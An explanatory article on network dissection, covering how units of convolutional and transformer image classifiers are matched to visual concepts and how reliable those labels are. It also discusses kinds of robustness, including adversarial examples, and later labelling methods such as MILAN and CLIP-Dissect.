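# Network dissection in image classifiers: locating concepts in units and using them to improve robustness and generalisation

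## What does it mean to locate knowledge in an image classifier?

Network dissection is a method for labelling the individual units of an image classifier with the visual concepts they respond to. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs a category, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the output is mostly right. The finished weights come with no explanation of what they do. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to recover part of that explanation. The method compares the places in an image where a unit is active with the places where a nameable thing appears, and gives the unit the name that fits best.

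Other researchers have since tried to use unit labels to repair classifiers. They mask units that change under an attack, delete units that carry a misleading cue, or use concepts to guide retraining. In doing so, they assume that a piece of knowledge sits in a particular place in the network, an assumption that combines several claims needing quite different evidence. Most of the experiments used convolutional neural networks, which were the standard design in computer vision for years, though transformers have since replaced them in some uses.

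### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across this grid. A filter is a block of weights. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. Laid out by position, the results form an activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. A unit of a convolutional layer is one such filter together with its map. (Many papers say "neuron" or "channel" for the same thing.)

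The next layer takes the whole stack of maps as its input, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns detected in the previous layer. Between some layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Later units therefore draw on more of the image and record position more coarsely. VGG-16, a widely used network, has 13 convolutional layers, and the last of them contains 512 units with a 14 × 14 map each, or about 100,000 numbers per image. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit uses everything in the layer before to compute a single number instead of a map. The final layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

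This design doesn't require units to represent anything a person could name, but *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gave evidence that some do. The researchers trained a network of an older and smaller design than VGG-16 on 2.4 million photographs. Each photograph was labelled only with one of 205 scene categories, such as bedroom or art gallery, and not with the objects in it, such as a bed or a painting. For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut them down to the active region, and asked crowdworkers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit.

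Units in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements such as horizontal lines. In the last pooling layer, which has 256 units, the workers named whole objects, including 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for different kinds of lamp. These were largely objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative clue to a scene, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. The object detectors therefore seem to be a by-product of learning to classify scenes. But 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and about 40% of the units in each layer fell below the researchers' threshold, which required at least 75% of a unit's images to fit its theme. The workers also saw only the images that each unit responded to most strongly, and those may be a poor guide to how it responds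 to other images.

### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A more familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, or heatmap, which shows where the evidence for one decision was by colouring each part of an image according to how much it influenced that decision. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead wanted to know what the network detects there.

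*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that heatmaps for bird photographs usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical. They don't show whether the classification depended on the colour of the head or the shape of the beak. Heatmaps are also local, in the terms of the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), because each describes one decision on one image, whereas a mapping from concepts to units describes the whole network.

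Because a unit's label is general, it does not show whether the unit mattered for any particular image. Some methods try to provide both general concepts and their importance for individual images. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian. The method attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted", which is much more useful than a heatmap highlighting the ox's flank.

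### Three claims about one unit

Suppose dissection has labelled a unit "snow". Someone who then says that the network's knowledge of snow is in this unit could mean any of these:

1. The unit responds to snow. Its activation is high where there is snow and low where there is none.
2. The classifier relies on the unit. Without it, the classifier would do worse on some images.
3. Changing the unit changes only what concerns snow.

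Evidence that a unit responds to a concept is correlational. Testing whether a unit detects snow requires images in which a person or a reliable program has marked the snow. It also requires many images without snow, because a unit that also fires on clouds and white sand is a poor snow detector, even if the images that activate it most show snow. Using new images makes the test stronger. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a scene-trained VGG-16 that seemed to detect airplanes, and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs not used in the training. A simple threshold on that unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes, but it doesn't show whether the later layers use the unit.

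Showing that a network relies on a unit requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, in which researchers set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure what changes. They don't retrain the network, because work on network compression has shown that a network can lose many units and recover its accuracy with further training. Testing a retrained network would therefore show what it can learn to do without rather than what it was using. Bau and colleagues ablated units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and found that the network became worse at recognising ski resorts.

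Ablation results are easy to over-interpret. If six units detect lamps, removing one may change very little even though the classifier uses all six, so experimenters also ablate units in groups. If removing a unit labelled "snow" lowers accuracy, the unit carried something useful, but this doesn't show that the useful information was about snow. The unit could be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, and the classifier could be relying on one that the label leaves out.

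The claim that a change to the unit affects only snow is the hardest to support, because the evidence has to cover everything that should have stayed the same. Overall accuracy is a weak check because, in a classifier with 365 equally common classes, total failure on one class lowers the average by less than 0.3 percentage points. The experimenter has to check each class separately and, within each class, compare images with and without snow. Side effects are easier to see in networks that generate pictures, since a classifier outputs only scores. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most specific to trees from a generator of church scenes, the area of trees in its pictures fell by 53.3%, the buildings stayed intact, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them.

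Anyone who deletes a "snow" unit to stop a classifier from relying on snow needs all three claims to hold for that particular network, because a concept's location is specific to one set of weights. The project page for *Network Dissection* shows a unit that detected dogs in a network trained to classify objects, but detected waterfalls after retraining on scenes.

### Kinds of robustness, and why they come apart

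Researchers usually act on units to make a classifier more robust, meaning that it performs better when its input changes. The term "robustness" covers several kinds of change.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that someone has altered by small perturbations chosen to cause errors. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, a classifier labels a photograph "panda", and after the addition of an unnoticeable pattern it labels the photograph "gibbon". The example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who computed the pattern η as

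η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error measure that training tries to reduce, θ the weights, x the image and y its true label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the error. The attack moves every value by the same tiny step ε in that direction. Each step is invisible, but an image has many pixels, and in a layer that adds up weighted inputs, all the steps change the sum in the same direction.

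Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by effects such as noise, blur or weather, for example a street photograph with fog over it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions chosen independently of the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance over small changes tailored to it.

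Out-of-distribution generalisation is accuracy on images that differ in source or style from the training images, such as a cartoon of a lighthouse when the classifier was trained on photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions into a dataset called ImageNet-R. A standard ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, misclassified 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary images of the same 200 classes.

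A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used. For example, cows in photographs tend to stand on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives examples in which recognition software correctly identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and cue the classifier handles worst, measures the damage from such cues. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst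 group. Misclassifying 40% of a group as rare as those 56 images could lower average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

A gain on one of these measures may leave another unchanged or make it worse. The simplest case is noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had a digit classifier that misread 89.4% of adversarially altered digits. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out, while the changes in an attack are chosen so that they don't. Hendrycks and Dietterich report roughly the reverse, where a defence that attackers had already learned to bypass still made a network's predictions noticeably steadier under common, accidental disturbances.

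The results differ again for changes of style. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, from 63.9% to 68.6%. The gap between renditions and ordinary images narrowed, but only because the error on ordinary images tripled. Heavily distorting the training images instead reduced the ImageNet-R error to 53.2%. When the test photographs of shopfronts came from France rather than North America, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the distortion methods the researchers tried helped much.

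Spurious cues even give a reason to expect conflict. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that an attacker can use the whole budget of changes on the bird if a classifier relies only on the bird, but must spread the budget if the classifier also uses the background. Adversarial training can therefore reward attention to the background. The argument is strongest when the budget limits the total size of the change (an ℓ2 attack). When it limits only the largest change to any pixel (an ℓ∞ attack), the attacker can alter the background without changing the bird any less, and the effect should appear only if the background signal is large in scale.

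Their experiments on twenty adversarially trained ResNets mostly support this. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell in step with ordinary accuracy, but it fell further on ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles. On Waterbirds, mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy more than in standard networks for all ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks and for six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

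The conflict does not always arise. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious cue when the training data are only moderately biased, or when the true cue is easier to learn than the spurious one. Their evidence comes from theory and synthetic data rather than photographs, and they agree that the trade-off persists in many cases.

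Even gains in worst-group accuracy, the measure most directly aimed at misleading cues, can disappear when the test images change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested a method called PDE, which did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original test images but lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy when the images within the minority group changed.

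## How does network dissection match a unit to a concept?

Repairing a network by changing its units requires a list of what each unit responds to. In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, crowdworkers made that list by looking at images and writing down what they saw, which takes too long for a network with thousands of units. Network dissection makes the list automatically. It treats each unit as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and scores the unit's outlines against outlines that people have drawn. The network needs no further training, because a researcher only has to run images through it and record the activation maps.

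### The labelled images

The comparison needs a probing dataset in which someone has marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues built one in 2017 by merging five existing collections, and called it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Its concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Source of the labels | Concepts | Average images per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Named by a program | 11 | 59,250 |
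| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |

(The rows add up to 1,376, but the researchers give a total of 1,197 classes. Probably some words appear in more than one category.)

Every concept corresponds to an English word, and the researchers kept only concepts with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels mark only the pixels where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

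This vocabulary limits what dissection can find. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. Broden has no such concept, so the unit gets a low score however reliable it is. A unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, can also score low because it overlaps with only a small part of what Broden marks as "chair".

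### From activation map to label

For each unit k, Bau and colleagues collect every value in its activation maps across all the Broden images. They then set a threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

Each unit has its own threshold because an activation value that is common for one unit may be rare for another.

The activation map is much coarser than the photograph. In the last layers of VGG-16, it has one value for every block of 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers therefore enlarge the map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps by blending neighbouring values. The enlarged map can be a few pixels out of place. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code that dissects a small ResNet in about 20 minutes, enlarges the maps differently and so gives slightly different results.

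Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold goes into a mask, M_k(x), and the rest stay out. How far a pixel exceeds the threshold no longer matters. If L_c(x) is the region of image x that carries the label c, the score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. The researchers add up the pixels first and divide once at the end, so images without the concept count too. If a "snow" unit also fires on clouds, the clouds enlarge the union and lower the score. There is one exception. The sums leave out images with no labels in the concept's category, since nobody marked textures in most of the street scenes, for example, and it would be wrong to penalise a "striped" unit for finding stripes there.

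The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04. Each unit gets only one label, even if several concepts exceed this threshold. A layer is summarised by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among its units' labels, so six units labelled "lamp" add one to the count.

IoU is a sensible score because it penalises labels that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that fires on pets and a set of six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture on which the unit fires, so a measure computed only on those pictures scores "animal" as highly as "pet". IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The researchers also tested 18 measures by removing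 half of a concept's labels at random, or by adding spurious ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU was one of only five measures that passed. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

### What a score of 4% means

Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 pixels in total. The unit's mask covers 5,000 of them, the 0.5% that the threshold allows. The concept, say "lamp", covers 20,000, and the two overlap on 1,000. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,000 = 24,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/24,000, or 4.2%. This is high enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, even though only a fifth of its mask lies on lamps.

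That score is still far better than chance. A mask scattered at random would have 2% of its area, or 100 pixels, on lamps and score 0.4%. So the unit does respond to lamps, but the label doesn't show what it responds to in the other four fifths of its active area. That area could contain lampshade-like objects or something unrelated.

A perfect lamp detector wouldn't score anywhere near 100% either. The mask can't grow beyond 5,000 pixels, so the best possible result is a mask that lies entirely on lamps, and this gives 5,000/20,000, or 25%. The ceiling depends on how common the concept is, and so does the difficulty of passing:

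| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 4% | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 100% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 81% | 10% |

No unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels. (These figures are approximate for real data, because the sums leave out some images and the mask may cover a little more or less than 0.5% of the rest.) The same cut-off is therefore lenient for rare concepts and severe for common ones. It affects colours most, because every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. An average colour covers about 9% of the area, so a unit can score at most about 5.5% for it.

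*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a sceptical review, objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues never explain why they chose the 0.04 cut-off. The small mask limits the score of even a perfect detector, which weakens the first objection. The second is fair, because Bau and colleagues report only that other cut-offs change the number of detectors without changing the order of the networks. That is a good reason to trust a comparison between two networks, but it doesn't show whether unit 85 really detects plants.

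The cut-off can also be too strict. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses weighted combinations of units as detectors and shows some that score below 0.04 but still seem to respond to a single concept. The evidence is a set of example images, so it is suggestive at best.

The 0.5% activation threshold has a larger effect, because it can change a unit's label. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. Fewer objects were found at tighter thresholds, and more units received general labels such as colours and textures at looser ones. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold "brown" was the best match for both.

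Arithmetic explains at least part of this. If the mask covers 4% of pixels instead of 0.5%, the highest possible IoU rises from 5% to 40% for a concept that covers 10% of pixels, and falls from 100% to 12.5% for a concept that covers 0.5%. The IoU therefore favours concepts that cover about as many pixels as the mask does. Zhou and colleagues defend the tight threshold because it shows what specifically a unit responds to most strongly. This is reasonable, but it means that the label "horse" describes only the unit's strongest responses, while the next layer also receives the weaker ones.

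### Do people accept the labels?

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205, the 2.4 million scene photographs from the 2014 study. They already had human descriptions of its units. Three raters had each written a short phrase for every unit, and the researchers had kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence if the raters disagreed. A unit counted as interpretable if further raters accepted its phrase as valid.

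For each interpretable unit, new raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, along with a phrase from either a person or dissection. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing its source.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
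| Human phrase judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Dissection label judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5, the last convolutional layer, network dissection's labels score within 20 percentage points of human descriptions. That is respectable for an automatic method, but the percentages exclude the 62 units for which people had no valid description either. If dissection's 71% is a share of the remaining 194 units, raters accepted its label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units.

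Acceptance rates vary widely between kinds of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 86% of scene labels and 75% of object labels at conv5, but only 39% of texture labels. Broden often lacks suitable labels for conv1 units, which respond mainly to colours and simple textures. Sometimes the label names a thing that contains the right pattern rather than the pattern itself. For example, people described one conv4 unit as detecting horizontal lines, but dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

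The test is also easy to pass because, as in the 2014 study, raters saw only the images that activated the unit most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that people who see the images that most activate a pet unit have no reason to reject the label "animal". The 71% is therefore best read as the share of labels that fit the unit's strongest responses. The next section covers stricter tests.

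### Why single units?

A unit's match with "lamp" may not reveal anything particular to that unit. At each position in the image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Other directions in that space correspond to weighted mixtures of units. If almost every direction matched some concept, the units would be no more meaningful than random mixtures of them. According to Bau and colleagues, this was the default assumption at the time.

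They tested it by rotating the space at random. After the rotation, each new "unit" is a mixture of all 256 old ones, but no information is lost, because a rotation can be undone. Write f(x) for the output of conv5, g for the rest of the network and Q for the rotation. A network that receives the rotated values r = Qf(x) can begin by reversing the rotation,

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr),

and it then gives exactly the same class scores as before. Accuracy stays the same by construction.

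The number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew, and the full rotation reduced it by 80%. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a later set of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene categories. The number dropped in both networks, but more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

They also checked that a network can learn from rotated values as easily as from the originals. They froze the lower layers of the scene-trained AlexNet and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

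Individual units therefore match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, so they are worth examining one by one. However, the experiment tested only random mixtures. A carefully chosen mixture might match "lamp" better than any single unit, and dissection would not find it because it scores units one at a time.

The rotated network can distinguish everything the original can, but dissection finds a fifth as many concepts in it. A low count shows that concepts don't line up with single units. The network may still represent those concepts, so finding no "snow" unit doesn't mean that the classifier ignores snow.

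The rotation experiment also illustrates why IoU should be computed over the whole dataset. One random mixture of units seemed from its top images to be an excellent head detector, but over all the images it matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

### The 2020 version

Hand-drawn outlines take a lot of work to make, and they limit the method to images that someone has already annotated. In later work, Bau and colleagues replaced them with a segmentation network, a separate program that marks which pixels belong to which concept. This let them dissect a classifier on the kind of photographs it was built for, using Places365 images that it had not seen in training.

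The threshold also changed, so the mask now covers the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%. This doubles the maximum score for common concepts, from 25% to 50% for a concept that covers 2% of pixels. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, although the cut-off stayed at 4%.

The number of concepts rose to 1,825, mostly because the researchers added four parts for every object: the top, bottom, left and right halves of its bounding box. With 335 objects, this yields 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. The concepts also include materials and colours, but no longer scenes or textures.

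The segmentation network makes mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. When a unit's activation and the segmentation locate an airplane in different places, the segmentation may be wrong.

The researchers applied this version to a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25. Objects therefore appear late and their parts somewhat earlier, though a difference of three parts is weak evidence for the latter.

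Unit 150 is the airplane detector from the first section. The network's training set has no "airplane" label, only scene labels such as airfield, hangar and runway, and not all of those photographs contain an airplane. The unit's IoU with the segmentation network's airplanes is 9.0%, while on ImageNet it reaches 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives airplanes and other objects equal weight however rare airplanes are. The accuracy can be much higher than the IoU because the unit only has to exceed a fixed value somewhere in the picture to classify an image, whereas a high IoU requires it to cover the whole airplane and nothing else.

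With 85.6% accuracy, the unit is a strong clue to airplanes, but it would be a very poor airplane detector by itself because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If its error rate is the same for airplanes and other images, it also fires on 14% of the other images. In the full collection, these false alarms would outnumber the airplanes it detects by more than 80 to one.

### Which networks have concept units?

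Because the score is computed automatically, researchers can compare whole networks. The most consistent pattern is that units in different layers match different kinds of concept. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, and objects and parts become common by conv5. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

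Differences between architectures are harder to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They take this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. However, the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG has the most unique detectors per unit. According to the sceptical review, even in ResNet only a small fraction of units pass the 4% cut-off for any concept, and up to 37 of them share the label "airplane".

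An experiment on AlexNet supports the suspicion about width. Bau and colleagues removed its fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 units to 768. The number of unique detectors rose clearly, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts, so width isn't the whole explanation.

The task a network is trained on strongly affects which concepts its units detect. Training on Places produces more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, presumably because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to identify it. Networks can also learn without human labels, from tasks such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting scrambled pieces of an image back in order. The ones tested had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The recolouring network had almost no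 colour detectors, which makes sense because its input was grey. A network that learned to match images with sounds had some units for people and cars, which make noise.

Details of the training procedure also affect which detectors emerge and how many. Three AlexNets that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes freely, with much the same result as their random rotation. ResNets use batch normalisation as standard and still have the most detectors, so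 the technique doesn't always lead to a low count.

These comparisons date from 2017 and cover only convolutional networks. Transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch draw on every other from the first layer, so they could in principle detect whole objects there. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues examined four transformers and a ResNet-50. They used the 63,305 Broden images and 50,000 from ImageNet, but labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, a later method that needs no outlines.

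Concepts appeared across the layers in much the same order. Colour units dominated the first layers, textures and materials were most prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants appeared in the late ones. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units had the label "green". Later layers had about as many labelled units but roughly twice as many different concepts, because fewer units shared a label.

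The 2017 finding that networks trained without labels did poorly looks dated, however. DINOv2, a transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images, had slightly higher match scores than the transformer trained with labels, and the share of its units that matched objects rose steeply in the last layer. This doesn't refute the 2017 result, since the networks, training tasks and scoring methods all differ. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only units that scored above the average for their layer, so their study can't show which network has more interpretable units overall.

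A unit's label can also change during training. In AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, roughly one pass through the Places205 images. Some units settled early, and one was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446. Others changed concepts. One unit switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another switched from roads to airplanes.

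The same thing happens when someone retrains a finished network for a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet from ImageNet objects to scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept and 117 changed. Most of the new concepts resembled the old ones in shape, texture or colour. One unit, for example, switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Retraining from scenes to objects left 135 units with the same concept. Nearly half of the old labels may therefore be wrong after retraining, so anyone who wants to act on a particular unit should dissect the network again first.

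## How do later methods label units, and how accurate are the labels?

Network dissection gives each unit one name from a fixed list. It needs photographs in which people have outlined everything on that list, and it uses only a unit's strongest activations. Later researchers built methods that allow longer labels, free text, or images without outlines, and most report better labels than network dissection. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how label quality is measured, and several of the usual measures are poor.

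### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and IoU score of network dissection but replaced single names with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. AND keeps pixels with both labels, OR keeps pixels with at least one, and NOT keeps pixels without a given label. For example, one unit of a ResNet-18 has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

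There are more than a billion ways to fill a three-slot formula from 1,105 concepts, even before choosing the operators. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They extend each of the ten best formulas found so far with further concepts, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. This can miss the best formula, because a good combination of three concepts may not contain a good combination of two. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents an exact search that discards only formulas that cannot be the best.

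Mu and Andreas tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of that rise is automatic, since a longer formula can fit the mask more closely. Units whose label changes meaning are better evidence that formulas improve the labels. With a single concept, unit 106 is labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and reaches 0.17. The unit evidently detects sports fields, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

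The researchers also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas that listed related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas that seem meaningless until one sees the images that activate the unit. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. The other ten detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. Someone who missed the rails would have called that unit polysemantic, so the 31% is a rough figure.

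Compositional Explanations still needs outlined images. *CoSy* (2024) points out that it also works mainly for convolutional units, which have an activation map to compare with the outlines.

### Descriptions in free text

Some units respond to things that such formulas can hardly express. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, show a unit that fires on grass near animals but not on grass without them. "Grass AND animal" fails as a label because AND applies to each pixel separately, and hardly any pixel is both. Their method, MILAN, describes each unit with a natural-language phrase instead.

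MILAN represents a unit by a set E, which contains the 15 images that activate the unit most, with a mask over the regions where the activation is in its top 1%. It then looks for the description d with the highest weighted mutual information,

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person who saw those regions would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit. The second term penalises stock phrases. For example, people might write "animals" for these regions with probability 0.10 and "horses" with probability 0.08, but write "animals" for 5% of all units and "horses" for only 0.2%. With λ = 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues use, "animals" scores −1.70 and "horses" −1.28, so "horses" has the higher score although it is the less likely phrase. Setting λ to 1 would give the ordinary mutual information,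 but would penalise common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions come out ungrammatical.

An image captioner estimates p(d | E), and a small language model estimates p(d). To train both models, the researchers collected a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. It covers about 20,000 units from seven networks: one transformer, plus ImageNet and Places365 versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN. Three people described each unit, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions.

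To compare MILAN with earlier methods, the researchers trained it on all networks but one, labelled the units of the remaining network, and measured how close the labels came to the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and gives a higher score when the meanings are closer.

| Network left out of training | Compositional Explanations | Network dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
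| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scores highest in every comparison, though on the last network it barely beats its own captioner. The near-zero scores for Compositional Explanations are suspicious, because its formulas fit units better than single names do when measured by IoU. The scores are probably low because people don't write descriptions as strings of ANDs and ORs. If so, BERTScore partly measures style, and MILAN learned its style from the same pool of annotators.

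MILAN's agreement with people was highest, at 0.28 to 0.52, on new units from networks in its training data. Agreement was 0.27 to 0.35 on new networks with a different architecture, training set or task. Some obvious errors were labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of the label for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

The human descriptions are an unreliable standard in any case. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave every unit in MILANNOTATIONS the same label, "depictions", and it matched the human descriptions better than the labels from any method they tried. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word was the safest match, and they conclude that the dataset can't serve as ground truth. This makes the table above much weaker evidence of how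 accurate the labels are.

### Labels without outlines

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for both outlines and annotators. They rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that other researchers had trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. CLIP can therefore judge how well any word fits any picture. The method has three steps:

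1. Take any set of probing images and any list of candidate words, and let CLIP score how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the images through the network under study and average each activation map, so that every unit has one number per image.
3. For each unit, find the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

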